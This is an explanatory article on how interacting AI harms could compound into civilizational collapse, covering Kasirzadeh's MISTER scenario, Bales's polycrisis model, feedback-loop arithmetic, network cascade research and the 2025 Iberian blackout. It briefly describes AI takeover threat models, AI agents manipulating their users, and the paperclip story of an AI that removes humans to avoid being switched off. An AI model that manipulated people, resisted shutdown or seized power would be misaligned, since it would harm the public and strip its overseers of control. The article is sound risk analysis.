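# Scenarios in which interacting AI harms compound into civilizational collapse

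## The perfect storm scenario and its six links

Much of the writing on existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) concerns a single catastrophic event, usually a machine far more intelligent than its makers escaping their control. A smaller literature describes a collapse caused by several harms that worsen one another over years or decades. In these accounts, AI makes deception easier, weakens computer security, extends surveillance, destabilizes the economy and erodes trust and legal rights. Societies continue to function but become less able to absorb shocks, until one causes them to collapse.

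The best-known account of AI harms compounding into collapse is the "perfect storm MISTER" scenario in Atoosa Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024, revised in January 2025 for *Philosophical Studies*). MISTER stands for Manipulation, Insecurity threats, Surveillance and erosion of Trust, Economic destabilization, and Rights infringement. "Perfect storm" comes from Sebastian Junger's 1997 book about a fatal storm in which several weather systems converged. Kasirzadeh uses the phrase for problems that people could manage one at a time but that together produce a crisis far worse than their sum.

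Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, uses two accounts to represent the whole class of gradual AI catastrophes, MISTER and the "gradual disempowerment" that Jan Kulveit and colleagues described in 2025. In gradual disempowerment, humans lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI systems take over their roles, and the loss becomes effectively irreversible without any dramatic break. MISTER also begins with slow erosion, but it ends in a sudden crisis.

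### Existential catastrophe and civilizational collapse

An existential catastrophe is human extinction or an unrecoverable loss of humanity's potential. The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the related term "existential risk" into this debate in 2002, according to *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, a post on the effective altruism movement's discussion site. His definition covered both the annihilation of Earth-originating intelligent life and a permanent, drastic reduction of its potential. Toby Ord's shorter definition is the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which Adam Bales uses in his model of an AI "polycrisis" (2025).

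The term "extinction" is too narrow because, as Greaves (2023) argues in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, some outcomes would be about as bad even though people survived them. In one example, a nuclear war or a pandemic leaves a much smaller population living at subsistence level, and advanced technological civilization never returns. In another, an oppressive regime uses technology to take permanent control of the world, and most people who ever live afterwards live badly. She also mentions extreme climate change that permanently cuts the number of people the Earth can support.

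Civilizational collapse is the breakdown of the institutions and infrastructure that sustain modern societies, such as power supply, markets, hospitals and government. The EA Forum reference entry *Existential catastrophe* warns against confusing it with existential catastrophe. Greaves gives a case of each without the other. Her permanent world regime is an existential catastrophe in which nothing need break down. Her other case is a collapse from which people rebuild after a few generations, which would be terrible but not an existential catastrophe, because a collapse is one only if people never recover.

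That condition is hard to apply at the time. Greaves considers a definition based on how things actually turn out, and imagines someone judging a totalitarian takeover shortly after it has happened. Even if the takeover looked permanent, the observer could not be certain that it was an existential catastrophe, because the regime might yet fall. Similarly, people in the ruins of a collapsed civilization would not know whether their descendants would rebuild.

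### The decisive and accumulative hypotheses

Kasirzadeh mainly aims to distinguish two hypotheses about how AI could cause an existential catastrophe. The decisive hypothesis, which she takes to be the conventional one, is that the catastrophe would be a single abrupt, large-scale event, usually caused by a superintelligent system, one that surpasses humans at achieving its objectives. She cites Ord as stating this view openly when he writes that a true existential catastrophe must by its nature be "the decisive moment of human history". Her alternative, the accumulative hypothesis, is that many smaller AI harms build up over a long period and weaken society until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. She compares this process to climate change, in which each emission of greenhouse gas seems minor but the total does the damage, and to the proverbial frog in slowly heating water.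 She also allows a weaker version, in which the accumulated harms lead to a catastrophe that is not existential.

The smaller harms are ones that researchers usually file under ethics or social policy. Kasirzadeh lists six categories:

- a lack of accountability and transparency about AI systems and their owners
- unfair or biased predictions and automated decisions
- the amplification of misinformation
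- threats to the privacy of individuals and groups
- malicious use, including the turning of beneficial tools to harmful ends
- systemic risks to political, economic and environmental stability

Most writers on existential risk treat the social harms of AI as a separate subject. Kasirzadeh quotes the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton as saying that his concerns about AI differ from those of the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru, which he does not consider "existentially serious". Under the accumulative hypothesis, the two subjects are not separate, because social harms can lead to existential catastrophe.

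The hypotheses also differ in how a disturbance spreads. On the decisive view, a superintelligent system can reach all important infrastructure and sets off a rapid cascade through the whole of humanity. It drives events in one direction, towards its own goals, and the checks that might have restrained it are absent or powerless. On the accumulative view, no single AI application threatens humanity's existence, and AI runs only some critical systems. Harms begin locally and compound, because a change in the economy, politics or society provokes changes in the other two, which then affect it in turn.

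Other philosophers have taken up the distinction. Vredenburgh's *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle* (2025) draws heavily on it to argue that many people in AI safety debates have too narrow an idea of how an existential threat could arise.

### Why the accumulative view needed a story

Two earlier stories illustrate the decisive hypothesis. In Bostrom's 2003 thought experiment, a superintelligent system aims to make as many paperclips as possible. It realizes that humans might switch it off, which would mean fewer paperclips, and that their bodies contain atoms it could turn into more of them, so it has reason to get rid of everyone. In the second story, which Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig attribute to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, a machine's task is to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics. It seizes the Earth's resources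 to build the computers it needs.

Both stories make two abstract claims easy to grasp, and a reader who remembers the paperclip story can reconstruct most of the argument. The first claim is that high intelligence can go with almost any goal, however pointless. The second is that an agent with almost any goal will find it useful to preserve itself and remove obstacles.

The accumulative hypothesis had nothing comparable. This matters because, according to *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026), people find it easier to imagine and talk about a threat tied to one catastrophic event, while harms that build up through daily use can escape attention. In an early draft, which set the scenario in 2035, Kasirzadeh similarly argued that the public responds to sudden, dramatic dangers but may not notice slow ones until they reach a critical level.

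Her remedy is MISTER, which she presents as an illustrative scenario, a hypothetical story detailed enough for a reader to follow a chain of causes from beginning to end. It is not a forecast, which would have to estimate how probable the events are. Bales compares his own, similar exercise to NASA's modeling of space mission failures, in which engineers look for failures plausible enough to deserve attention without having to prove that any will occur.

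### The world of 2040

The scenario is set in 2040. Ordinary objects, even mirrors and refrigerators, exchange data over the internet, and cities and factories are far more automated than today. AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own initiative for people or firms, are everywhere, and this connected world depends on the most advanced AI systems. Its vulnerabilities have been growing for years before the crisis begins. Kasirzadeh describes these accumulated harms, the scenario's background conditions, under the headings of the acronym.

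She starts with manipulation. People can now hardly tell fabricated images, recordings and videos from real ones. Anyone with a political purpose can use AI to produce propaganda tailored to each recipient, for example to sway elections, incite unrest, weaken the opposition or exploit existing social divisions. In Jedlička's summary of the scenario, AI assistants and agents themselves do the manipulating, so the influence comes from tools that people consult every day.

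Insecurity takes three forms, of which the digital one matters most to the scenario. Criminals use advanced AI to break into household devices, and breaches that at first looked isolated turn out to form a pattern of spying. The same devices are also well suited to botnets, networks of machines that an attacker controls without the owners' knowledge. In 2040 these botnets, acting with some autonomy, launch distributed denial-of-service attacks, which overwhelm a target with traffic from many machines at once. The targets now include national power grids and communication networks, and each attack is somewhat more sophisticated than the one before.

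In the next link, biological insecurity, private laboratories with little expertise in synthetic biology use AI to develop pathogens that spread more easily and kill more people, and malicious users turn medical tools to making weapons. Kasirzadeh cites a real precedent from 2022, when Fabio Urbina and colleagues at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals published work examining whether AI methods from drug discovery could help create toxic agents resembling the nerve agent VX. She takes the result as a warning that machine learning, combined with specialist knowledge, can substantially lower the technical barriers.

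She calls the third form epistemic insecurity, meaning insecurity about what is true. Every society depends on institutions and habits for checking claims and passing on knowledge. In the scenario, AI-generated content looks like authentic documentation, so traditional authorities can no longer settle what happened, and shared methods of verification decay. In private life, people used to trust a message because it came from a friend or relative, which protected personal channels from large-scale manipulation. By 2040, synthetic messages imitate trusted senders well enough to remove much of that protection, and people have trouble authenticating even their own correspondence and records.

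Surveillance has meanwhile spread through both democracies and authoritarian states. Kasirzadeh names two early warnings, China's social credit system and PRISM, a surveillance programme of the US National Security Agency, and adds more recent reports of governments using spyware against their own citizens. By 2040 these separate initiatives have become a global practice. The main effect on public life is that citizens censor themselves because they believe someone may be watching, whether or not anyone is. Kasirzadeh draws here on research by Margot Kaminski and Shane Witnov (2014) into how that belief changes behaviour. She regards self-censorship as an especially insidious threat to democracy because nobody has to coerce citizens into it.

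The economic background is the only part of the scenario that she quantifies. Since the late 2020s, companies across many industries have deployed AI quickly and done little to manage the consequences, and by 2040 the world economy is in a period of unprecedented instability. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% hold over 70% of wealth. Rival digital blocs have formed, and AI-enabled manipulation has already destabilized the financial markets.

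Rights infringement is the last component of MISTER. Kasirzadeh matches each component to a type of AI social risk that researchers already study. The risks on her list that affect rights most directly are biased automated decisions, which can wrongly deny people opportunities or resources, and intrusions on privacy. This component therefore overlaps with surveillance, since citizens who censor themselves because they are being watched give up part of their freedom of expression.

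### The crisis in six links

Each of these conditions has its own history, and societies have so far lived with all of them. The crisis begins when one event activates them together. It unfolds through six causal links, some of which overlap in time, as the unrest in Link 3 does with the technical failures in Link 4.

*Link 1: AI-driven cyberattacks black out power grids on three continents.* This event triggers the collapse, and Kasirzadeh calls it the tipping point. The attacks are coordinated to hit critical grids at the same time, and they are the culmination of years of escalating cyber threats. Whole continents lose power, which stops essential services and leaves billions of people in darkness.

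*Link 2: Economies and markets crash.* The blackouts set off what Kasirzadeh describes as a domino effect. Economies that depend on electricity and connected machines suffer major crashes. Financial markets also collapse, because the blackouts hit them when manipulation has already made them unstable.

*Link 3: Unrest spreads, and earlier disinformation and distrust block the return of order.* The economic losses and the failure of systems that people rely on quickly lead to protests and riots in many places. Before the blackout, years of faked media and targeted disinformation had persuaded many people of divisive stories about one another and about those in charge. The blackout turns latent hostility into open conflict, while these beliefs deepen the divisions and hamper every effort to restore stability.

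*Link 4: AI failures spread through healthcare and communications.* Meanwhile, AI systems begin to fail. They had always contained small errors and inefficiencies that mattered little in normal conditions, but volatile markets, regulatory upheaval and repeated adjustments to the algorithms now magnify them. Failures reach hospitals, communication networks and other critical infrastructure, adding to the disorder. Kasirzadeh's accumulative reasoning is most explicit at this step. Each failure stays within its own sector and seems far from existential on its own, but the failures interact and add up to a global disaster.

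*Link 5: Global coordination fails, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.* By now cyberattacks, manipulation, lost trust, economic breakdown and violations of rights have combined to cause general dysfunction worldwide. Governments are too busy with crises at home and broken infrastructure to organize a common response. States and armed groups launch military action out of desperation or to exploit an opportunity, and they may use AI in warfare without any legal constraint.

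*Link 6: The collapse cannot be reversed.* Systems essential to civilization's functioning and survival have failed together, and each failure makes the others harder to repair. Kasirzadeh words this last step more cautiously than the earlier ones, writing that recovery is extremely challenging and that irreversible collapse has become a real possibility. Such a collapse would be an existential catastrophe, reached without a superintelligent machine at any point.

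## What it means for harms to interact

Kasirzadeh's story depends on harms that worsen one another, but a story about one crisis cannot establish that AI harms tend to combine in this way. Bales argues for the general claim in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, without a date or a plot. A threat model is a systematic account of how something could go badly wrong. His consists of three claims, which he names in capitals:

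- HARMS: AI will bring several distinct harm factors, each of them one way in which AI causes harm.
- INTERACTION: together, these factors will do much more damage than the sum of what each would do in isolation.
- CATASTROPHE: the total damage, interactions included, will cause or constitute an existential catastrophe.

Bales claims only that each of them is plausible. He assumes a near future that broadly resembles the present and deliberately leaves AI's benefits aside.

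He also deliberately words CATASTROPHE loosely, so that it can be true even if the catastrophe would have happened without the interactions. He concentrates, though, on cases in which they make the outcome much worse or more likely. All three claims could therefore hold in a world where the harms interacted strongly but one of them, such as an engineered pandemic, would have caused a catastrophe by itself. MISTER requires more, because Kasirzadeh's point is that no single harm in it would have been fatal.

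### Seven harm factors

Bales lists seven harm factors and says the list is incomplete. Four are forms of misuse: cyberattacks, surveillance (including the inference of private facts from public data), disinformation, and weapons development, especially of biological weapons. The fifth is accidents. The last two, lower wages with higher unemployment and the concentration of wealth and power, are systemic, meaning that they result from the actions of many people and organizations rather than from one person or event.

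Some of these harms can be attributed to AI only under certain conditions. Accidents happen without AI, so AI adds to them only if it does worse than the systems it replaces. Bales suggests that firms might deploy AI because it is cheaper, even if it makes more mistakes than people do, or that AI might make fewer mistakes but run systems so interconnected that one mistake brings them all down. AI's effect on jobs is also uncertain, since it may raise productivity and create new tasks for people. Even then, Bales argues, unemployment could rise temporarily while workers learn the skills those tasks require.

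At the sizes Bales can document, most of these harms are very far from catastrophic. His example of an attack on essential services, WannaCry, cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. He notes that disinformation campaigns have plausibly had little effect on election results so far. His survey dates from February 2025, when he judged the cyber and biological skills of language models to be rudimentary, and he warns readers to treat it as a snapshot. Larger harms since then would strengthen HARMS, but they would not by themselves support INTERACTION, which concerns how the harms affect one another.

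### How some harms make all the others worse

One harm factor might directly worsen another. For example, cyberattacks might spread AI-developed weapons by making it harder to keep the necessary knowledge secret, and people alienated by inequality might believe disinformation more readily. Seven factors make 21 pairs, and a separate argument for each would be long and speculative, so Bales argues for INTERACTION through a general mechanism. If some harms reduce society's capacity to respond to challenges, they will make every other harm worse. He describes four ways this could happen.

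The most political of them starts from unemployment and inequality. Bales draws on 2023 work by Peter Turchin and a book from the same year by Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson. As inequality rises, more people try to join the elite to escape relative poverty and gain a share of power. Some conclude that they will never succeed under the existing system and try to overthrow it, with support from a wider public that inequality has alienated. The resulting conflict can bring coup attempts and chronic instability, and a government fighting for survival does its other work less well.

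Responding to AI-enabled attacks also leaves companies, regulators and charities with less money and staff for other problems. Bales gives the example of Covid, which at its peaks left Britain's health system with little spare capacity. Repeated disasters can also cause what researchers call disaster fatigue, in which people become defeatist and institutions stop making good use of their remaining resources.

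His third mechanism is inaction by elites. Wealth protects people from many harms, since someone who can pay for a private hospital loses little when an accident closes the public one. The people with the most power to act may therefore notice the damage least and have the least reason to repair it. This mechanism fits the slow build-up of harms better than the crisis in MISTER, because a continental blackout would affect private hospitals too.

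Finally, disinformation can give people false beliefs and make them distrust reliable sources while AI is changing society so quickly that even careful people struggle to keep up. If the public cannot agree on what is happening, it will struggle to agree on a response.

These mechanisms make interaction plausible, but most of the support comes from settings without AI, such as a pandemic and the history of inequality. Harms can also reduce one another. Bales gives the example of dramatic AI accidents that persuade governments to regulate AI carefully, which then limits other harms. AI could even strengthen governments that use it well. He expects damaging interactions to dominate in the worst scenarios, which are the ones he wants to understand. His argument shows that harms could combine badly, but not how often they would.

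### Counting harms without inventing interactions

INTERACTION compares a total with the sum of its parts, so it depends on what counts as a part. Bales himself raises the worry that anyone could turn one harm factor into two by dividing the harm of disinformation into the harm from what people spread on Monday and from what they spread on Tuesday. His answer is partly pragmatic. HARMS requires several factors under a natural and useful division, and a division by weekday is neither. He accepts that this is a matter of degree.

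The worry is more serious for the concept of interaction than for the concept of harm, because dividing harms carelessly can create an interaction where none exists. Suppose a false rumour convinces nobody on first hearing but many people on the second. If it spreads on Monday and again on Tuesday, neither exposure alone does any harm, but together they cause a riot. Under the definition, this is a large interaction, even though there is only one harm, which does more damage when there is more of it. Merging harms can instead hide an interaction. Someone who grouped cyberattacks and disinformation together as "AI misuse" would count one harm factor and no interaction, although the same events took place.

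How harms are labelled does not change the total damage, but it does change the share attributed to interaction. A reasonable test of whether two harms are separate is whether people could change one without changing the other, and whether they have different causes and remedies. Cyberattacks and disinformation pass this test, because better network security does not stop rumours and fact-checking does not protect power stations. The rumour's two doses fail it. Within MISTER, surveillance and rights infringement are a doubtful pair because they overlap, so adding both harms and then their interaction risks counting some of the damage twice. Bales also warns against double counting, but does not give a rule for avoiding it.

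His definition also leaves open how much more damage counts as "much" more. Harms that together did slightly more damage than the sum of their separate effects would be interacting, but that small excess would not be enough for the harms he documents to end civilization.

### Where Bales's model ends

Bales describes three pathways, which he calls speculative, from interacting harms to existential catastrophe. All three involve concentrated power and a society that has become bad at responding.

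In the first, extreme power concentration, the benefits of AI go to a small number of people, companies or countries. Autonomous weapons and surveillance let rulers keep power without many other people's cooperation, and disinformation weakens the institutions that might have stopped them. If the result is a lasting dictatorship, or a world under a few monopolies or superpowers, humanity may never reach the good future it could have had. This seems to conflict with the earlier argument that AI weakens governments. Bales replies that both could happen, in different countries or one after the other, for example if a weak state falls to a coup whose leaders then build a strong one.

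The second pathway is systemic control loss. Groups that hand decisions to AI outcompete groups that do not, until AI systems make most of the choices that shape society. Many of these systems would serve the narrow interests of their owners, and competition between them might waste resources or end in war. Others would pursue measurable stand-ins for what people want, such as gross domestic product in place of wellbeing. Bales concedes that the world already works somewhat like this. He thinks AI could make it worse because power would be more concentrated, human preferences would have less influence, more capable systems would act on a larger scale, and nobody has experience of a society that runs this way. Changing course would be difficult because elites might benefit from the arrangement and any group that stopped using AI would fall behind.

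The last pathway is an AI takeover, the standard worry on the decisive hypothesis. Bales claims only that a takeover is more plausible in a society already in polycrisis, and does not argue for it independently. AI systems working for powerful people would start with a great deal of power, so they would need less ability, and less willingness to take risks, to seize the rest. A few large concentrations of power may also be easier to capture than many small ones. A weakened society would be slow to notice the danger and to agree on a response. People who had lived through a polycrisis might be warier of AI, but Bales doubts that this would outweigh the damage to their capacity to act.

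None of these is a collapse in the sense of MISTER's Link 6. In the first two, much still functions, but for the wrong people or towards the wrong ends. Bales comes closest to Kasirzadeh's ending when he adds in a footnote that weakened societies would be more vulnerable to other catastrophes, such as pandemics or nuclear war. His work therefore supports the build-up of harms in MISTER much more than its conclusion.

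### Four patterns that "compounding" can mean

Kasirzadeh calls her scenario, MISTER, a perfect storm. Lawrence, Homer-Dixon and colleagues object to that phrase in *Global polycrisis* (2024) because they think it implies a temporary coincidence, when the crises that political leaders describe this way often cause or worsen one another. They define a global polycrisis as the "causal entanglement of crises in multiple global systems" that significantly degrades humanity's prospects. It need not be an existential catastrophe. The harms in MISTER affect one another, so it fits this definition better than it fits the metaphor.

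Causal entanglement still covers several patterns, and so does the everyday word "compounding". Four of them are worth keeping apart.

Two harms can grow together because they have a common cause. Lawrence and colleagues give the example of an ageing population, which increases demand on hospitals and shrinks the workforce. If neither harm affects the other, they don't interact, and the damage is the sum of the two. The exception is when both draw on the same limited resource, such as a government's budget. *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk* (Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues, 2025) points out that hazards which merely occur at the same time can then do more damage together than they would separately.

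In *one-way amplification*, one harm makes another more likely or more severe, with no effect in return. Lawrence and colleagues explain that climate heating disrupts habitats and brings people into contact with unfamiliar animals, which makes a virus more likely to jump to humans and start a pandemic. The pandemic does not heat the climate in return. Arnscheidt and colleagues use "amplification" more broadly, for any process by which a hazard causes a catastrophe much larger than its direct impact. They distinguish it from vulnerability, a property a system has before anything goes wrong. In their terms, the low trust of 2040 is a vulnerability, and the process by which it turns a blackout into riots is amplification.

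In a *cascade*, one failure sets off another, which sets off the next. In the 2008 financial crisis, the collapse of the investment bank Lehman Brothers started a cascade of defaults. The later failures in a cascade would not have happened, or not then, without the earlier ones, whereas amplification worsens a harm that might have happened anyway. MISTER's step from blackouts in Link 1 to market crashes in Link 2 is a cascade, with some amplification because the markets are already fragile.

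In a *reinforcing loop*, harm A worsens harm B, and B worsens A in return. For example, a pandemic can push a healthcare system into crisis, which then makes the pandemic worse. Researchers call this positive feedback, though its effects are usually harmful. Negative, or stabilizing, feedback instead shrinks a disturbance, as when investors sell overvalued assets and the price falls back.

Removing one harm has a different effect in each pattern. When two harms share a common cause, removing one leaves the other unchanged. With one-way amplification, removing the amplifying harm reduces the other, but not vice versa. Breaking a cascade prevents only the harms that come after the break. In a reinforcing loop, reducing either harm also reduces the other.

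Observers cannot tell the patterns apart just by knowing that two harms tend to occur together. Lawrence and colleagues make this criticism of the World Economic Forum's network maps of global risks, which draw on surveys of leaders and experts in business. The lines on these maps show which risks respondents expect to occur together, not whether one causes the other. A similar map of AI harms might link surveillance to distrust in all four cases.

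Bales briefly describes a feedback loop in which disinformation disrupts society, the disruption raises unemployment, and unemployment alienates people and makes them more susceptible to disinformation. He adds that a loop is most worrying when it loses little strength from one cycle to the next.

### A reinforcing loop in numbers

Take two harms, distrust and surveillance, and suppose that each would stand at 1 if the other did not exist. People who feel watched trust the authorities less, and authorities who face a distrustful public watch it more closely. All the numbers here are invented, and they say nothing about how strongly surveillance and distrust affect each other in reality. Writing D for distrust and S for surveillance:

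D = 1 + aS

S = 1 + bD

Here a is the distrust that each unit of surveillance adds, and b is the surveillance that each unit of distrust adds. Substituting one equation into the other gives D = (1 + a)/(1 − ab) and S = (1 + b)/(1 − ab), so the total harm is (2 + a + b)/(1 − ab).

| a | b | Distrust | Surveillance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0 | 0.6 | 1 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 2.1 | 2.3 | 4.4 |
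| 0.5 | 0.9 | 2.7 | 3.5 | 6.2 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 20 | 19 | 39 |

When a and b are both zero, the total of 2 is the sum of the separate harms. In the next row, distrust increases surveillance but surveillance does not affect distrust. This one-way amplification raises the total modestly, to 2.6, so harms can interact without a feedback loop.

When each harm increases the other, their effects compound. One extra unit of distrust adds b units of surveillance, which add ab units of distrust, and so on. The product ab is the share of an increase that returns after one trip round the loop. With a = 0.5 and b = 0.6, 30% returns, later trips soon become negligible, and the total harm is about 4.4. With a = 1 and b = 0.9, 90% returns and the total reaches 39, almost twenty times the sum of the separate harms. Only a loop this strong comes near what Bales means by "much" worse.

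When ab = 1, each disturbance comes back at full size, and when ab is above 1, it comes back larger. In either case there is no stable level, and the formula no longer gives a meaningful answer. Distrust could not grow without limit in reality, so the harms would grow until something outside the two equations stopped them, perhaps a reform, an exhausted treasury or a collapse.

A strong loop also takes longer to develop. With ab at 0.3, two trips close nine-tenths of the gap between the starting level and the final one. With ab at 0.9, this takes 22 trips. If each trip took a year, a society in the worst row of the table would need two decades to get most of the way to its total of 39, and for the first few years it would look much like a society that was going to be fine. This slow buildup fits Kasirzadeh's picture of gradual accumulation, and it gives people time to respond.

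Suppose they do, and independent courts begin to supervise surveillance, so that each unit of it causes half as much distrust as before. This balancing response lowers a from 1 to 0.5 while b stays at 0.9, and the total falls from 39 to about 6.2. Removing the distrust that people started with for reasons unrelated to surveillance, while leaving the loop unchanged, would lower the total only to 20. When the loop is weaker, removing the original distrust can lower the total more than halving a does. Starting from a = 0.5 and b = 0.6, halving a leaves a total of about 3.4, while removing the original distrust leaves about 2.1. Whether it is better to weaken a connection or reduce a harm at its source therefore depends on how strong the loop already is.

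Small errors in the estimates also matter a great deal near the limit. If a is 1.05 instead of 1, with b at 0.9, the total is about 72 instead of 39. In the row above, where a is 0.5, the same 5% error changes the total only from 6.2 to 6.5. A writer who claims that two AI harms will spiral out of control needs either strong evidence that the product exceeds 1 or a precise estimate of a value close to it, and effects between social conditions are seldom known to within 5%.

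These equations cannot reproduce the blackout in Kasirzadeh's MISTER scenario, which destabilizes a world that had been coping for years. With a and b fixed, a shock that doubled both starting levels would double the total, from 39 to 78, but no shock of any size could make a stable society unstable. For a trigger to do that, the connections must grow stronger as damage accumulates.

Lawrence and colleagues use a picture common in the study of complex systems, a ball in a valley that stabilizing feedbacks roll back after each nudge. Slow stresses, such as rising inequality, make the valley shallower. A fast trigger event then pushes the ball out, although the same push would have done little when the valley was deep. Arnscheidt and colleagues find a consensus in research on societal collapse that a particular hazard may start a collapse but the system's internal feedbacks carry it through.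 The picture explains why background conditions and triggers both matter, but not where the edge of the valley is. Network theory can be more exact about that.

### Why coupled networks can fail abruptly

*Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2010) studies what happens when two networks depend on each other. Its example is a power grid and the communication network that controls it. Power stations depend on the communication network for instructions, and the network's computers depend on the power stations for electricity.

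In their model each network consists of many nodes with random links between them, and every node in network A depends on exactly one node in network B, which depends on it in return. If either partner fails, so does the other. A node also fails if it loses its connection to the giant component, the one large cluster that spans the network. A crisis then unfolds in steps:

1. Some fraction of the nodes in A fail at random, and their partners in B fail with them.
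2. The gaps break A into pieces. Nodes outside the giant component stop working, which disables their partners in B.
3. B now breaks up as well, along different lines because its links are different, and the nodes that it loses disable more nodes in A.
4. The damage passes back and forth until no further nodes fail or no large working cluster remains.

The result depends on the share of nodes that survive the initial failure, which Buldyrev and colleagues call p. For two coupled random networks whose nodes have ⟨k⟩ links each on average, a giant working cluster remains only if p is at least 2.4554/⟨k⟩. The preprint of the same paper (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009) gives the threshold for a single random network as 1/⟨k⟩. With an average of four links per node, a single network keeps its giant cluster until 75% of its nodes have failed, while the coupled pair loses it after about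 39% have failed.

Coupling changes how networks fail as well as the threshold at which they fail. As more nodes fail in a single network, the giant component shrinks smoothly to nothing. In the coupled pair, the working part at the threshold still contains a share 1.2564/⟨k⟩ of all nodes, or about 31% with an average of four links per node. If slightly more nodes fail at the start, the working part drops to zero, a jump that physicists call a first-order transition. A single network with the same initial damage would still have about 54% of its nodes working.

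The loop arithmetic helps to explain the jump. In the equations of Buldyrev and colleagues, the threshold is the point at which the loss that A passes to B, multiplied by the loss that B passes back for it, equals one (ab = 1). But a and b are no longer fixed. Losing a few nodes from a network with plenty of links disconnects hardly any others, because there are other paths around the gap, but once the network has lost many nodes, each further loss disconnects more of those that remain. So a and b rise as damage spreads, and a large enough initial failure pushes ab past 1. The size of the trigger therefore matters, as it does in MISTER.

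Hubs, the few nodes with very many links, help a single network withstand random failures, which mostly hit minor nodes while the hubs hold the rest together. Coupling two networks also reverses this advantage, because a hub in one may depend on a minor node in the other and fail with it. Buldyrev and colleagues found that for the same average number of links, pairs of networks with a more uneven distribution of links were easier to destroy. Engineers could therefore make the pair fragile by making each network robust separately.

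In this research, "abrupt" describes how the outcome responds to the size of the initial damage, not how quickly the collapse happens. *Simultaneous first and second order percolation transitions in interdependent networks* (Zhou, Bashan and colleagues, 2012) found that during a cascade at the threshold, the working part of the system shrinks slowly along a plateau, through many steps, before collapsing completely. An observer could mistake a system on this plateau for one that had stabilized, but would also have longer to intervene.

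Not every connection produces a jump. A 2010 review, *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks*, reports that when only a small fraction of the nodes depend on the other network, the pair breaks down gradually, as a single network does. Above a certain degree of coupling, the breakdown becomes abrupt. The kind of abrupt transition also depends on the range of the interactions, according to *Dynamics of cascades in spatial interdependent networks* (2023). Arnscheidt and colleagues illustrate the trade-off in connecting systems with a thought experiment in which a hundred ladders lean against a wall and somebody ties them together. Any one ladder is now much less likely to fall, but if they do fall, they all fall at once.

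These results are about mathematical networks and have limited bearing on a collapse of civilization. Buldyrev and colleagues illustrate the model with the blackout that hit much of Italy in September 2003, when the shutdown of power stations disabled communication nodes, which caused more power stations to fail. They use the real locations of both networks but assume that each internet server depends on the nearest power station, so they don't reconstruct the actual event. The model is also much less suited to trust, markets or rights than to cables and computers, because people don't lose trust in a government just because one particular thing it depends on has failed. The analogy is closer for power grids, although the basic model has no backup generators, repair crews or operators who can run a station by hand.

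## Could AI-driven cyberattacks black out three continents?

In Link 1 of the MISTER scenario, AI-driven cyberattacks black out power grids on three continents. Link 4 also involves machines that stop working, as AI errors spread through healthcare and communications. Real blackouts are better evidence for judging Link 1 than the network models are.

### How a power grid fails and restarts

A grid stores very little electricity, so its operators have to match supply to demand every second. All the generators on an alternating-current grid turn in step, at a frequency of 50 cycles a second in Europe. If demand exceeds supply, they slow down and the frequency falls. Operators must also keep the voltage, the electrical pressure that drives current, within a fixed range. If the frequency or voltage moves too far from normal, it can destroy equipment, so automatic devices disconnect any generator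 or line in danger. This protects the equipment, but the grid then has to run without it, which may push other generators and lines past their limits. A large blackout is usually a cascade of such disconnections.

The blackout of Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 was not an attack. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) by ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission grid operators, reconstructs it second by second.

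- 12:32:57: generators producing 355 megawatts disconnect near Granada.
- 12:33:16: another 727 megawatts disconnect near Badajoz.
- 12:33:17: a further 928 megawatts disconnect across five provinces.
- 12:33:19: the frequency is falling, and Spain and Portugal lose step with the rest of continental Europe.
- 12:33:21: all the alternating-current lines from Spain to France and Morocco disconnect.

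The voltage was too high. Generators can hold voltage down by absorbing what engineers call reactive power, so each generator that disconnected let the voltage rise further, which caused more disconnections, faster than any operator could act. Automatic systems in both countries cut off some customers to save the rest, but that is a remedy for too little supply and could not stop the voltage from rising. The three main losses of generation came to about 2,000 megawatts, about 6% of the electricity the two countries were using, but they led to the loss of all of it. Digital Substation, a trade publication, puts the load lost at 25,638 megawatts in Spain and 5,900 in Portugal. More than 50 million people had no power.

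Restarting a grid is slow because most power stations need outside electricity to start. Operators begin with "black-start" plants, often hydroelectric, which can start unaided. They build a small powered island around each one, add customers only as fast as supply grows, and then join the islands together. They can also draw power from a neighbouring grid that is still working.

Spain used both power from a neighboring country and black starts to restore its grid after the 2025 blackout. The grid operator, Red Eléctrica, re-energized its first substation, at Hernani near the French border, with power from France at 12:43, ten minutes after the collapse (Red Eléctrica, 2025). According to Power Peak Digest, some of the first black-start attempts failed and some lines tripped repeatedly. It reports that Portugal's transmission system was fully restored at 00:22 the next day and Spain's at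 04:00. By 07:00, Red Eléctrica had restored 99.95% of Spanish demand.

People behaved well in the meantime. CIS's *88.2% positively valued civic behavior during the blackout* (2025) reports a survey that the Spanish state polling institute published within a week. In it, 88.2% of respondents rated the conduct of neighbours and strangers as good or very good, 3.8% rated it bad or very bad, and 78% had not been afraid. Newsday (2025) described squares in Barcelona full of people reading and playing chess. Trust in the official account was weaker, with 59.6% saying the government had given too little information and 26.6% attributing the blackout to a deliberate act such as a cyberattack. This distrust did not lead to unrest, but the outage lasted less than a day and happened in spring, so it was a mild test of MISTER's prediction of riots.

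### Why separate grids do not fall together

The April 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal barely spread to the rest of Europe. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout*, a summary of the investigation, calls it the most severe in Europe in more than 20 years, but reports only a brief disruption in a small area of southwest France and nothing significant elsewhere on the continent. When the connecting lines disconnected, they cut Spain off from help but protected the grids on the other side. Those grids still had power to supply, and *Expert panel to investigate blackout in Portugal and Spain* (2025), from the EU's energy regulator, ACER, lists the links to France and Morocco among the means of recovery.

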